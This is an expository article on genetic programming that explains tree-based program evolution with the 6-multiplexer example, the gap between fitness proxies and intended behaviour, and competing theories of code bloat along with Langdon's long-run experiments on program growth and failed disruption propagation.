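# Why genetic programming is hard to control: bloat, premature convergence and the gap between fitness functions and intended behaviour

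## How genetic programming searches for programs

Genetic programming (GP) is a search method that keeps a population of programs, scores each one by running it, and makes new programs by recombining and altering the better ones. It is one of the evolutionary algorithms, which imitate natural selection. Cramer (1985) evolved small programs for multiplying numbers in a language with tree-shaped syntax, and made new programs by exchanging branches of those trees. John Koza's 1992 book *Genetic Programming* established the field. More recently, systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve have used large language models as the mutation operator, the step that alters a program.

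The user of a genetic programming (GP) system does not write any of the final program. *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming* (Poli, Langdon and McPhee, 2008) describes this as the method's main appeal, because nobody has to know the form of the solution in advance. It also means that the user controls the result only indirectly, by choosing some building blocks, a scoring rule and a few settings before the run. A few problems recur in practice. Programs grow without getting better, and the population loses its variety too early. Sometimes the score leads the search away from the solution, and sometimes a program gets a high score without doing the intended job.

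### Programs as trees

In most GP systems a program is a tree. Each inner node holds a function, such as AND, and the branches below it supply the function's arguments. Each leaf holds an input or a constant. The allowed functions make up the function set, the allowed leaves make up the terminal set, and the two sets together are called the primitives. To run a program, an interpreter computes the lowest branches first and passes their values up to the root, whose value is the program's output.

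A standard test problem, the 6-multiplexer, shows how this works. A multiplexer is a switch that uses address bits to select a data bit. In the 6-bit version, two address bits, a1 and a0, form a binary number from 0 to 3 that determines which of four data bits, d0 to d3, the program should output. If a1 is 1 and a0 is 0, the address is 2 and the program should output the value of d2. Koza (1991), in *A Hierarchical Approach to Learning the Boolean Multiplexer Function*, used the 11-input version to illustrate the whole method.

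Suppose the terminal set is the six inputs and the function set is AND, OR, NOT and IF, where (IF x y z) returns y when x is 1 and z when x is 0. Then this tree of ten nodes, written with each function in front of its arguments, solves the problem:

(IF a1 (IF a0 d3 d2) (IF a0 d1 d0))

The primitives must meet two conditions. The first, which Poli and colleagues call closure, is that every function must accept any branch as an argument, because GP will eventually put it there. Division fails this condition when the divisor is zero, so it is commonly redefined to return 1 in that case. The second condition is sufficiency, meaning that some combination of the primitives expresses a solution. AND, OR and NOT can express every Boolean function, but the four arithmetic operations, a variable and a few whole numbers can only approximate the exponential function.

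Fitness is a number that measures how well a program does. The evaluator, the software that runs and scores candidate programs, tries each program on a set of fitness cases, which are test inputs with their expected results. The 6-multiplexer has only $2^6 = 64$ input combinations, so the evaluator can try them all, and fitness is the number of correct outputs. A program that always outputs 0 scores 32, because the right answer is 0 in half the cases. A program that always outputs d0 scores 40, because it gets all 16 cases with address 0 right, and half of the other 48 by chance.

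### The loop

With these pieces the algorithm is short:

1. Create a population of N random trees from the primitives.
2. Run every program on every fitness case and record its fitness.
3. If a program solves the problem, or the run has reached its last generation, stop and return the best program so far.
4. Select parents, giving fitter programs a better chance.
5. Make a child from them by crossover, mutation or plain copying.
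6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until there are N children, let them replace the old population, and go back to step 2.

For a concrete set of numbers, Langdon (2017), in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, ran the 6-multiplexer with a population of 500. His random starting trees had depths between 2 and 6, some of them full to the same depth in every branch and some with branches that stopped early. Fifty generations at that size come to 1.6 million runs of a program on a fitness case, and the cost of each run rises with the size of the tree. (Langdon let his populations go on for far longer than fifty.)

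Step 4 usually uses tournament selection. The system draws k programs at random and takes the fittest as a parent. Crossover needs two parents, so the system runs two tournaments. Only the order of the scores matters, so a program with 64 correct outputs beats one with 63 just as it beats one with 30. This prevents one outstanding program from filling the next generation with its children, but a lead of one case is still enough to win.

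The tournament size k sets how strong the selection is, and the effect is easy to work out. The best program wins every tournament it enters. If crossover makes all the children, there are 2N tournaments per generation, so its expected number of wins, assuming no ties, is

$$2N\left[1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{N}\right)^{k}\right] \approx 2k.$$

Langdon used tournaments of 7, in which the best of 500 programs wins about 14 times on average and the middle-ranked program about 0.2 times. With tournaments of 2, the figures would be about 4 and 2. Larger tournaments exploit good programs faster but reduce variety somewhat.

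Step 5 mostly means subtree crossover. The system picks a random node in each parent, removes the branch at that node from a copy of the first parent, and puts a copy of the second parent's branch in its place. Here is one such crossover on the 6-multiplexer:

```
first parent          second parent           child

IF                    AND                     IF
├─ a1                 ├─ a1                   ├─ a1
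├─ d2  <- remove      └─ IF  <- copy          ├─ IF
└─ d0                    ├─ a0                │  ├─ a0
                         ├─ d3                │  ├─ d3
                         └─ d2                │  └─ d2

└─ d0

fitness 48            fitness 48              fitness 56
```

The first parent does not use a0, so it gets the 32 cases with a0 = 0 right and half of the rest. The second parent is always right when a1 is 1. Otherwise it outputs 0, which is correct in half of those cases. The child combines the part of each parent that works. It fails only in the eight cases with address 1 where d0 and d1 differ. If a later crossover or mutation replaces the last leaf with (IF a0 d1 d0), the problem is solved.

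This cut was lucky. If the same branch had replaced the first parent's a1 instead, the child would have been (IF (IF a0 d3 d2) d2 d0), which scores 40, no better than the bare leaf d0. Nothing in the procedure favours the good cut over the bad one. The only quality control is selection, which removes the bad child a generation later.

In a tree whose functions take two or more arguments, most nodes are leaves, so crossover that picks nodes uniformly at random often only swaps one leaf for another. Koza therefore suggested picking function nodes 90% of the time, and many systems do, though Langdon's system chose among all nodes with equal probability.

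Mutation needs only one parent. Subtree mutation replaces a random branch with a new random one, and point mutation replaces the primitive at a single node with another that takes the same number of arguments. According to Poli and colleagues, crossover typically makes 90% or more of the children, mutation makes around 1%, and any others are unchanged copies. Langdon used crossover alone.

### Code, behaviour and score

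Programs with different text can behave identically. On the 6-multiplexer, a program's behaviour is its list of 64 outputs, so no test can distinguish two programs with the same list, however different their trees look. For example, (AND a0 d1) behaves like (AND d1 a0), d2 behaves like (NOT (NOT d2)), and (IF a1 d2 d0) behaves like (OR (AND a1 d2) (AND (NOT a1) d0)).

Such duplicates are the normal case, as a count shows. There are $2^{64}$, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, possible lists of 64 outputs. Now take Langdon's function set, which had four functions of two arguments each (AND, OR, NAND and NOR), and consider only trees with exactly 15 functions and 16 leaves. Such trees come in 9,694,845 shapes, and each shape allows $4^{15}$ choices of functions and $6^{16}$ choices of leaves:

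$$9{,}694{,}845 \times 4^{15} \times 6^{16} \approx 2.9 \times 10^{28}.$$

That is about 1.6 billion trees per behaviour on average, at a single modest size. The surplus grows with every node added.

The score discards even more information, since it has only 65 possible values and about $4.9 \times 10^{14}$ different behaviours score exactly 48. The two parents in the crossover above have the same fitness, yet their outputs differ in 24 of the 64 cases. Selection acts only on the score, crossover and mutation act only on the code, and none of them acts directly on the behaviour that the designer cares about.

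Some of the code may have no connection to the behaviour at all. Consider this program, in which T stands for any branch whatever:

(OR (IF a1 d2 d0) (AND (AND a0 (NOT a0)) T))

Since a0 and (NOT a0) are never both 1, (AND a0 (NOT a0)) is always 0. ANDing T with it therefore always gives 0, and ORing that 0 with the rest of the program changes nothing. The program behaves like (IF a1 d2 d0) and scores 48 whether T is one leaf or ten thousand nodes. GP researchers borrow a term from genetics and call T an intron, meaning code that cannot affect the program's output. With Langdon's functions, code is an intron when it feeds an AND or a NAND whose other input is always 0, or an OR or a NOR whose other input is always 1. Conditionals can also produce introns. In (IF a1 (IF a1 d2 T) d0), the inner IF affects the output only when a1 is 1, and in that case it returns d2, so the value of T is never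 used.

Langdon distinguishes introns from what he calls constants, branches whose output is the same in every fitness case. In the example, (AND a0 (NOT a0)) is a constant, and it is not safe to alter. If crossover replaces (NOT a0) with d1, the branch no longer always gives 0, and T can affect the program's output. Changes inside T alone are harmless by definition, so a child that differs from its parent only there has the same fitness. Selection on fitness cannot distinguish the two, even if the child is many times larger. This contributes to bloat, which is growth in program size without a corresponding gain in fitness.

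### What the designer controls

Poli and colleagues list five decisions the designer makes before a run: the terminal set, the function set, the fitness measure, the parameters of the run and the rule for stopping. The parameters include the population size, the tournament size, how often each operator applies, and usually a cap on the size or depth of trees. They advise a population of at least 500 and say that runs typically last ten to fifty generations. They are fairly relaxed about the other parameters, since in their experience many different settings work. They are more careful about the primitives, because adding or removing a few functions can considerably change the sizes and shapes of the random starting trees and so unintentionally bias the search.

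No one sets the size of the resulting program, its structure or the method by which it solves the problem. Koza presented it as a strength that size and shape emerge from evolution under the pressure of fitness. It also means that a designer who wants a particular size, structure or method has to specify it indirectly. A cap on depth rules out some trees, and a choice of primitives makes some methods easier to express than others. Everything else has to go into the fitness function, which Poli and colleagues call the "primary (and often sole)" means of stating what the problem requires. If the score counts only correct outputs, nothing in the run favours short or readable programs, even if the designer wants them.

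A fitness function is usually a proxy, a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of what they actually want. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) makes the same observation about machine learning in general, and explains that people use proxies because they find it hard to state high-level goals precisely in mathematics. Goodhart's law describes the problem with proxies, which is that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once someone optimises it. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a remark of this kind about monetary policy in 1975.

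The words "tends to" matter in that definition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a positive correlation between a proxy and a target over an ordinary range of outcomes does not show that the choice with the highest proxy value also has the highest target value. It adds that this does not mean every proxy turns harmful, or that stronger optimisation always makes the target worse. Maier and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that serious divergence is plausibly the default under strong optimisation.

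The 6-multiplexer is about as favourable a case as GP offers, because the 64 fitness cases cover every possible input, so a program that scores 64 is correct. A perfect score doesn't guarantee correct behaviour when the cases are only a sample. If the designer tested 32 of the 64 combinations, $2^{32}$ behaviours, more than four billion, would earn a perfect score, and only one of them would be the multiplexer. In most practical problems, the designer can test only a sample. For example, a designer can test a robot controller from a few dozen starting positions, but not from every possible one.

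## Why evolved programs grow: the competing explanations of bloat

In the early 1990s, GP researchers began to notice that the average program size in a run often stayed roughly level for some generations and then climbed quickly, without a matching rise in fitness. Poli and colleagues wrote in 2008 that the cause of this growth had been a mystery for over a decade. Not all growth is bloat, since the random starting programs are small and often have to grow before they can satisfy all the fitness cases. Bloat makes programs slower to run and harder to read, and may make them less accurate on inputs outside the fitness cases.

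Bloat is puzzling because an ordinary fitness function doesn't measure size, so being longer doesn't directly improve a program's score. If programs keep growing anyway, long programs must have some indirect advantage, and researchers have proposed at least five explanations of what it is.

### Size changes only through selection

On average, crossover removes as much code as it inserts, although it seems the obvious cause of bloat because it is the step that changes a program's size. In the crossover shown earlier, a parent of four nodes exchanged one leaf for a four-node branch from a parent of six. One child has seven nodes and the other, (AND a1 d2), has three, so the children have ten nodes in total, as the parents did. Many systems keep only one child, but chance decides which parent comes first, so either child is equally likely to be kept.

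This holds for any symmetric crossover, meaning one in which the probability of choosing particular crossover points does not depend on the order in which the system drew the parents. Uniform choice of nodes is symmetric, and so is Koza's rule of choosing function nodes 90% of the time. For all such operators, Poli and McPhee derived what they call the size evolution equation, which Poli and colleagues give in this form:

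$$E[\mu(t+1)] = \sum_{\ell} \ell \; p(\ell,t)$$

Here $\mu(t+1)$ is the mean program size in generation t + 1, and $p(\ell,t)$ is the probability that selection picks a program of size $\ell$ from generation t. The right-hand side is simply the expected size of a selected parent. Crossover does not appear in it at all. Subtracting the current mean gives the expected change, where $\Phi(\ell,t)$ is the proportion of programs of size $\ell$ in the current population:

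$$E[\mu(t+1)-\mu(t)] = \sum_{\ell} \ell \,\bigl(p(\ell,t)-\Phi(\ell,t)\bigr)$$

Suppose a population has ten programs, four with one node and six with eleven. The mean size is (4 × 1 + 6 × 11) / 10 = 7. If the one-node programs score so badly that selection never picks them, every parent has eleven nodes, and the expected mean of the next generation is 11. The second equation gives this increase as 1 × (0 − 0.4) + 11 × (1 − 0.6) = 4. Crossover produces children both smaller and larger than 11 nodes, but it doesn't change their expected mean. If selection were random, $p$ would equal $\Phi$ for both sizes and the expected change would be zero.

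The equation shows that symmetric crossover cannot by itself make programs grow. Lee Altenberg had suggested in 1994 that crossover does this, because a program can grow without limit but cannot shrink below one node. Experiments also count against his idea. Tackett concluded in 1994 that average growth is proportional to selection pressure and that bloat does not occur when the system ignores fitness completely, as Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024) report in *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*.

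Later results in Langdon's *Quadratic Bloat in Genetic Programming* (2000) fit this. He evolved 6-multiplexer populations for up to 600 generations, using tournaments of seven. As the programs became very large, crossover almost stopped changing their scores. In all ten runs, the share of tournaments in which all seven candidates tied rose towards 100%, and the winner of a tied tournament is chosen at random. Langdon suggests that programs grew more slowly than he had predicted because of this loss of selection pressure.

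The equation restricts what an explanation of bloat can look like but, as Poli and colleagues point out, does not explain bloat itself. If programs grow, selection must on average be picking long programs more often than their share of the population, or short ones less often. Tackett's result does not show which of the five explanations is right either, because all five depend on selection.

### Hitchhiking and protection

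Tackett's own explanation was hitchhiking. Researchers working with genetic algorithms on bit strings had seen useless stretches of a string spread through the population because they were next to useful ones. Tackett showed that the same thing happens in GP trees, where copying a branch that raises fitness also copies any introns attached to it. This explains how useless code spreads, and why it spreads only under selection. It explains less well why the amount of useless code should increase, since the introns attached to a good branch could just as easily be small.

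According to the protection theory (also called replication accuracy or defence against crossover), programs grow because code that doesn't affect their behaviour protects them from harmful crossover. Most crossovers that change a program's behaviour make it worse. Late in a run, hardly any child beats its parents, so the children that survive are mostly those that do as well as their parents. A program with a lot of inactive code has more such children, because a randomly placed cut is more likely to fall where it does no harm.

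Suppose two programs have the same ten active nodes, the second also has thirty nodes of introns, and a cut in active code ruins the child four times out of five. Then 20% of the short program's children keep its score. For the long program, three-quarters of cuts fall in the introns and do no harm, and a fifth of the remaining cuts are also harmless, so 80% of its children keep its score. The two programs tie in a tournament, but the long one will have four times as many children that keep the parent's score. Since long parents tend to have long children, the process can repeat in the next generation.

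On this account, growth should be fastest when the operators do the most damage, and it should depend on how the damage is distributed. Langdon mentions a case of Poli's in which introns give no advantage. If mutation changes each node with a fixed probability, say 1 in 20, then ten active nodes all stay unchanged about 60% of the time, with or without thirty introns beside them. Introns protect a program only when the operator makes a fixed number of changes to each child, as ordinary crossover does.

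Only inviable code, the researchers' term for introns such as T in the earlier example, is safe from crossover, because a cut inside it cannot change the result. Much of the surplus code in evolved trees is merely unoptimised. For example, (NOT (NOT d2)) is longer than it needs to be, but a cut in the middle of it changes the result. Sean Luke tested the theory by marking the inviable code and forbidding crossover inside it, which removed any protection it could give. The amount of inviable code fell considerably, but the trees grew even more because unoptimised code took over.

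That is strong evidence against protection by inviable code as the whole story in tree-based GP. It does not show that protection never contributes.

### Removal bias

Terry Soule and James Foster proposed another mechanism, which depends on where inactive code sits in a tree. If a branch cannot affect the output, nothing below it can either, so inactive code collects towards the bottom, where branches are small. A crossover that removes an inactive branch therefore tends to remove a small one. Its replacement can come from anywhere in the other parent and is bigger on average.

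The intron example from the previous section shows the asymmetry in numbers. With a single leaf for T, the program

(OR (IF a1 d2 d0) (AND (AND a0 (NOT a0)) T))

has eleven nodes. Its eleven branches, one starting at each node, have sizes that add up to 33, so a branch cut at random from a copy of this program has three nodes on average. Only one cut is safe whatever the other parent supplies, and that is the cut at T. It removes one node and inserts three on average, so the child still scores 48 and has gained two nodes. At the other extreme, a cut at the root removes all eleven nodes and usually produces a much smaller and worse program.

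Averaged over all possible crossover points, gains and losses in program size cancel, consistent with the size evolution equation. But most children that lose a lot of code are damaged, and selection removes them. Removal bias therefore makes programs grow even though crossover as a whole has no size bias.

Removal bias, unlike protection alone, also predicts growth when a system discards every child that is worse than its parents and keeps the parent instead. Bad crossovers then do a program no harm, so introns have little left to protect against, but the harmless changes still tend to be enlargements. Soule and Foster tried two versions of such a crossover. When they kept only children that were strictly better than their parents, growth nearly stopped. When they also kept children that were equally good, programs grew substantially, though less than under standard crossover.

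We would expect this if growth occurs mainly through neutral children. Luke objected that both versions fill the population with copies of parents, which might delay growth merely by slowing evolution. The objection has some merit, but mean fitness still improved faster under the strict version than under standard crossover, so the search as a whole had not stalled.

Luke's alternative explains bloat without introns. Changes deeper in a tree tend to alter fitness less, and large trees have deeper nodes, so large parents have more children that lose little fitness. Deep branches are also small, so changes there again remove little code. Soule's removal bias then looks like a special case in which deep changes have no effect on fitness.

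### More long programs than short ones

The explanations so far are about what crossover does to particular programs, but Langdon and Poli started from the space of all programs. They noticed that, above a certain size, the share of programs with any given fitness no longer depends on size. Poli and colleagues illustrate this with trees of NAND gates on three inputs. As the trees get larger, the proportion that compute each of the 256 possible Boolean functions settles at a limit.

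The number of possible programs rises exponentially with size. Trees with one more function and one more leaf than the 6-multiplexer trees counted in the previous section are about 88 times as numerous. If the same share of trees scores exactly 48 at both sizes, about 88 times as many of the larger trees have that score.

After a while, better programs become hard to find. Selection discards the worse ones, so the search moves among programs that do as well as the best so far. Most of those are long, so a search that isn't biased by size will tend to find longer ones. Langdon, Soule and colleagues (1999) concluded in *The Evolution of Size and Shape* that this is the main cause of bloat. They tested the protection theory by experiment and by analysis, and called it "incomplete". They argued that bloat does not depend on trees or crossover, and that any search that allows solutions of varying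 length will produce it unless something biases the search against longer solutions.

The theory predicts shape as well as size. If the search wanders at random among equally fit programs, its trees should come to look like typical random trees. The usual depth of a binary tree with n functions is near $2\sqrt{\pi n}$, which is about 80 levels for a tree of 1,000 nodes. A full tree of that size would have ten levels, and the deepest possible one about 500. Langdon followed ten populations on the 6-multiplexer and ten on a problem of fitting a fourth-degree polynomial. On average, they moved close to the predicted shape and stayed near it as they grew. Protection and removal bias, as usually stated, do not predict shape.

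This argument is incomplete, however, because crossover rearranges the programs already in the population rather than drawing at random from the space of all programs, and it does not change their mean size. The abundance of long programs can therefore have an effect only through selection, if longer children are more likely to keep their parents' score. That requires a mechanism, such as removal bias. Langdon seems to accept this, since he says that his theory does not deal much with mechanisms and that the other theories are not wrong.

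### Crossover keeps making small programs

Crossover bias, the most recent of the five explanations, comes from Poli, Langdon and Dignum, who developed it directly from the size evolution equation. Crossover cannot change the mean program size, but it changes how sizes are distributed around the mean, producing many tiny programs balanced by a few very large ones.

In the earlier population of ten, selection has picked only parents with eleven nodes. If all functions take two arguments, each parent has five functions and six leaves. A child is a single leaf when the cut falls at the root of the first parent and at a leaf of the second, which has a probability of 1/11 × 6/11, or about 5%. A child of 21 nodes is equally likely, by the reverse pair of cuts. Crossover therefore immediately recreates the tiny programs that selection had just eliminated. If selection removes them again and treats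 all other programs equally, the expected mean size rises from 11 to about 11.5 nodes.

More rounds of crossover make the imbalance much worse. Poli, Langdon and Dignum (2006), in *On the Limiting Distribution of Program Sizes in Tree-based Genetic Programming*, asked what sizes a population would end up with if crossover acted on it indefinitely, with no selection. They argued that crossover eventually breaks every connection between one part of a tree and another, so that all shapes of a given size become equally likely. For functions that take *a* arguments each, they proposed that the proportion of programs with n functions approaches

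$$\Pr\{n\} = (1-ap)\binom{an+1}{n}(1-p)^{(a-1)n+1}\,p^{\,n}$$

This is a Lagrange distribution of the second kind. One can read it as a two-step recipe. Grow random trees by making each node a function with probability p and a leaf otherwise, then weight each resulting size by the number of nodes. The constant p follows from the mean size of the population. For two-argument functions and a mean of 11 nodes, p is exactly 1/3, and the formula gives these proportions:

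| Program size (nodes) | Share of the population |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% |
| 3 | 14.8% |
| 5 | 11.0% |
| 7 | 8.5% |
| 9 | 6.8% |
| 11 | 5.6% |
| more than 11 | 31.1% |

More than half of the programs have seven nodes or fewer, even though the mean is 11. Very small programs are useless on most problems of interest. On the 6-multiplexer, the best single leaf scores 40, so it loses every tournament that includes a program scoring 48. If selection rejects all single leaves from the population in the table and treats all other programs alike, the expected mean rises from 11 to 13.9. If it also rejects the three-node programs, the expected mean rises to 16.4. Crossover then makes more small programs, selection rejects those, and the mean rises again.

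In a real run, selection interferes in every generation, so the population may not come this close to the limiting distribution. These jumps are therefore illustrations rather than forecasts. Banzhaf and Bakurov note a related result by Dignum and Poli that bloat is more acute if crossover has time to spread out the program sizes before selection begins.

Poli, Langdon and Dignum tested the predicted distribution by running crossover without selection on populations of 100,000 programs for 500 generations, using functions of one to five arguments in separate runs. The observed and predicted frequencies nearly coincide in their plots. The mean sizes also behaved as the size evolution equation implies, drifting a little up or down: from 31 to about 27 nodes with two-argument functions, from 121 to 109 with three, and from 341 to 362 with four. When they applied one round of crossover to the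 proposed distribution numerically, they got almost the same distribution back, with errors below 0.05% in the case they report in detail.

They proved the result only for functions of one argument, and they considered only systems in which all functions take the same number of arguments. For practical purposes, the evidence is still about as strong as any in this field. It supports the claim about crossover without selection, but using that claim to explain bloat also requires assuming that small programs are unfit.

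In one of Langdon's ten polynomial runs, the population did not bloat. At generation 7 it found a high-scoring program with only one function and two leaves, and it never escaped from that program. After generation 35, about 90% of the population were copies of it. This is a single run, and the other nine populations did bloat, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a search always drifts towards long programs because they are more numerous.

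The same study of program sizes also gives an idea of how much effort goes into retrying tiny programs. In a population with a mean of 27 nodes, crossover without selection would recreate a given one-node program about every 16 crossovers, a given three-node program every 89 and a given five-node program every 448. (The figures correspond to a system with two functions and two kinds of leaf.)

### Where the explanations conflict

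Most of these accounts can be true together, even in the same generation. Removal bias and crossover bias both leave the mean size unchanged before selection, and both give a reason why selection then favours longer programs. Crossover bias works by eliminating very small programs, while protection and removal bias work among reasonably good ones.

The sharpest disagreement is between the search-space theory and the two theories about harm from crossover. In *An Analysis of the Causes of Code Growth in Genetic Programming* (2002), Soule and Heckendorn tested three hypotheses against each other: protection, removal bias and drift, their name for the search-space theory. Soule, with Langdon and others, had concluded in 1999 that the search space was the primary cause of bloat.

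Soule and Heckendorn tested the protection hypothesis by adding mutations of single nodes. Swapping one primitive for another does not lengthen a program, so if such mutations make programs grow faster, the extra growth must be an indirect response to the damage they do. Growth did increase, which Soule and Heckendorn regard as strong evidence for protection. This result does not contradict Luke's experiment, which showed only that trees can grow without the protection of inviable code.

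For removal bias, they compared the sizes of the branches that crossover removed and added with the resulting change in fitness. Larger removals went with larger losses, while the size of the added branch mattered much less. That is the asymmetry removal bias requires, observed directly. (They also concluded that the nodes near the root become effectively fixed early in a run.)

Soule and Heckendorn add, less convincingly, that their results "seem to refute" drift. The search-space theory concerns how many programs of each size have a given fitness, and a correlation between branch size and damage is not evidence about that count. The correlation does weaken the stronger claim that the count is the main cause of bloat in tree-based GP, because it shows a more specific mechanism at work. Langdon's finding that evolved trees are close to the typical random shape does not support the stronger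 claim either. The Lagrange model also makes every shape of a given size equally likely, so crossover alone would be expected to produce such populations.

However, a cause specific to subtree crossover cannot explain bloat in every system. Poli and colleagues describe a model by Banzhaf and Langdon that has no trees. It represents each program as a fitness value, an amount of active code and an amount of inactive code, and a mutation operator with no size bias changes the two amounts. The model still reproduced several effects seen in GP runs. It is too simple to identify the cause of bloat in a real system, but it makes it unlikely that crossover bias is necessary.

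Recent work on linear GP, in which a program is a sequence of instructions, takes a different route to the same conclusion. Huang, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fitness With Search Spaces By Fitness Supremums*, studied an operator that only adds and removes random instructions. They first derived a bound on how bad a program can be, given that it differs from an optimal program in δ instructions:

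$$|f(\rho)-f(\rho^*)| \le c\,\bigl(A\,\delta + B\,(L-\delta)\bigr), \qquad B \le A$$

$f$ is the error, $\rho$ the program, $\rho^*$ the optimal program and L the maximum length. A limits how much further a differing instruction can take the program from the correct result, B is the same limit for a matching instruction, and c converts that distance into error. The worst possible error therefore rises linearly with δ, or stays level if A equals B. If programs at different distances are about equally likely to have any particular error within the bound, the average error rises as well. Huang and colleagues then argue that programs bloat because, at a given distance from the optimum, adding instructions is more likely to produce a better child than removing them.

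Their argument does not depend on crossover or introns. But it attributes growth to the improvements that growth makes possible, and bloat is by definition growth without a corresponding improvement. The argument seems to better explain why programs get longer while the search is still making progress than why they keep growing afterwards. The paper also criticises an earlier quantitative model by McPhee and Poli for assuming an infinite population and a fitness function with only two values.

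In 2008 Poli and colleagues wrote that the field still had no single accepted theory of bloat, and in their 2024 review Banzhaf and Bakurov still describe several without choosing one. The theories differ in how much they can predict. Protection and removal bias predict that programs will grow, but not how fast. Langdon notes that people had come to expect exponential growth by applying the protection argument to generation after generation, but tree-based populations do not grow exponentially.

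## What happens when growth is left unchecked

An ordinary GP run of ten to fifty generations is too short to show whether bloat ever ends. McPhee found that he could not safely extrapolate from the first hundred generations on one problem to longer runs. Langdon followed the example of Richard Lenski's laboratory, which has been breeding bacteria since 1988 and still saw beneficial mutations after 60,000 generations. He let GP populations keep evolving on the 6-multiplexer for thousands of generations after they had solved it.

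His main runs used populations of 500 programs and the settings given earlier. Each run was set to stop after 10,000 generations or when a tree reached a million nodes, and every run reached the size limit first. He also ran ten populations of only 50 programs for 100,000 generations with no limit on tree size. The largest tree in those runs had 115 million nodes.

### Growth after the problem is solved

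Generation 312 of the first main run was the first in which all 500 programs had a perfect score of 64. No program could improve after that, but the trees kept growing until one hit the size limit in generation 5,355. The nodes that can influence the output, called effective code, averaged only 497 per program and did not grow in step with the trees.

The programs' effective code was also nearly the same. In generation 4,000 of one run, the trees ranged from 843 to 328,723 nodes, but all their effective code occupied 721 positions around the root. Almost every program shared 82 of those nodes. Langdon calls such a population functionally converged, because its programs behave identically even though most of their code differs.

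If every program has the same score, selection is random and should not favour long programs. But crossover still occasionally produced an imperfect program. After generation 312, about a third of generations had only perfect programs, 28% had one imperfect program and 18% had two.

With tournaments of seven, each program enters about 14 of the 1,000 tournaments in a generation, so when only one program is imperfect, the score affects only about 14 tournaments. This was enough to sustain growth because the imperfect programs tended to be small. In a typical run, 90% of them had a smaller than average first parent, which supplies the root and usually most of the code. Each time selection removed such a child, the mean size rose slightly, and these increases added up over thousands of generations.

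Mean size also fell for long stretches, too steadily to be chance. Langdon suspected that smaller programs with good resistance to crossover were spreading, but he found no hard evidence of this.

### How a change disappears on its way to the root

Crossover did so little damage mainly because of constants, such as (AND a0 (NOT a0)) in the earlier example. Introns were too rare to explain it. In the 500 generations after generation 312, 99.6% of children differed from their first parent only in code beneath a constant. Such a change can break the constant, but it lowered the child's score only about once in 260 times, compared with about two times in five for changes elsewhere.

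Constants arise easily because most operations lose information. Langdon measures the information in a node's output by its entropy. If the output is 1 in a fraction p of the 64 fitness cases and 0 in a fraction q, the entropy in bits is

$$S = -64\,(p\log_2 p + q\log_2 q).$$

An input such as a1 is 1 in half the cases, which gives 64 bits of information. The AND of two different inputs is 1 in only a quarter of them, which gives 51.92 bits. By the same formula, the AND of four different inputs has 21.6 bits, the AND of all six has 7.4, and a constant has none. A gate's output can't contain more information than its two inputs together, and usually contains less. In Langdon's runs, constant functions soon made up a few per cent of all nodes.

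The effect of a change fades in the same way. Suppose crossover replaces a branch deep in a tree, and the new branch gives the opposite output in all 64 cases:

1. The node above combines the branch with a1 by AND. When a1 is 0 the result is 0 either way, so the change survives in only 32 cases.
2. The next node combines that result with a0 by OR. When a0 is 1 the result is 1 either way, which leaves 16 cases.
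3. Four more such nodes, each with a different data bit as its other input, leave a single case.
4. One more node can remove the difference in that case too.

Once the old and new outputs agree at some node in every test case, all outputs above that node are also unchanged, so the child must have the same score as its parent. Langdon and others call this failed disruption propagation.

Langdon (2022), in *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, measured how often an error inside a large evolved program fails to change its output. He evolved programs to compute the first 20 Fibonacci numbers, took one large tree from each of ten runs, and replaced the value at each node in turn with a random integer while the program was running. The output did not change in 99.7% of about 9.7 million trials. Adding 1 to the value instead had almost the same effect. Most of the disruptions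 he traced ended at a multiplication by zero or at a function that returned a default value, both of which stop an error regardless of its size.

Depth mattered most, with each further level of nesting removing between 18% and 28% of the remaining disruption. At that rate, about 4% to 14% would remain after ten levels. A change could affect the output at 7.5% of the nodes in the smallest tree, which had 771 nodes, but at only 0.03% in a tree of 53,305.

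This robustness also appears in random trees that have not evolved. Langdon, Petke and Clark (2021), in *Dissipative Polynomials*, generated ten random trees of 25,001 nodes that only add and multiply, and changed one branch in each. Nine of the ten changes had no effect at the root for any of 1,001 test inputs. In one tree, the new branch differed from the old at 1,000 of those inputs, by about 1 on average. A multiplication two levels up shrank the difference to about 0.0001, and rounding then erased it at more and more inputs until it was gone after 113 levels. The sample is small, but it shows that ordinary computer arithmetic is enough to produce the effect.

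### Why robustness slows improvement

Most nodes of a large tree are far from the root, so most crossovers happen too deep to affect the score. The effect of a beneficial change at that depth is just as likely to disappear as the effect of a harmful one. Langdon (2021), in *Evolving Open Complexity*, concludes that without fitness differences to guide it, evolution becomes a random walk.

More fitness cases help only a little. According to *A Trillion Genetic Programming Instructions per Second* (Langdon, 2022), if the cases are independent and equally good at exposing changes, their combined effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of their number. Going from 100 cases to 10,000 would then only double it, though well-chosen cases could do better. Restricting crossover to nodes near the root would make its effects visible, but the deeper code could no longer adapt and would only add bulk.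 Langdon instead proposes building large systems from many shallow programs, so that most changes are within 10 to 100 levels of a point where fitness can be measured. He has not shown that such a system evolves better.

### Does bloat have a limit?

The long multiplexer runs suggested to Langdon that bloat limits itself. A random cut falls in the effective code with a probability equal to that code's share of the tree. A generation has as many crossovers as the population has members, so on average one of them hits the effective code when

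$$\text{tree size} \approx \text{population size} \times \text{size of the effective code}.$$

Once programs exceed a certain size, damaged children become rare and selection has little to act on. For the main runs, this size is estimated at 500 × 497 = 248,500 nodes.

Tree size should then go up and down at random. A random walk that can get stuck at zero is known as gambler's ruin. In GP, zero corresponds to a population of single leaves, since crossover between leaves only produces leaves. Langdon thinks a population of large trees is unlikely to get there. As trees shrink, crossover cuts hit the effective code more often, small programs begin to fail again, and selection restarts the growth.

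He tested the idea on the ten populations of 50, for which he expected a limit near 25,000 nodes. The median of the mean tree size was 42,507, which is reasonably close for a rough argument. But the largest tree in each run had at least 3.6 million nodes, over a hundred times the estimate. By the end of every run, the mean size had fallen to 6% or less of that run's largest tree. The formula therefore seems to describe a typical size, which individual trees can far exceed. He also had to assume the size of the effective code in eight of the ten populations, because they never solved the problem.

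### Problems that allow finer improvements

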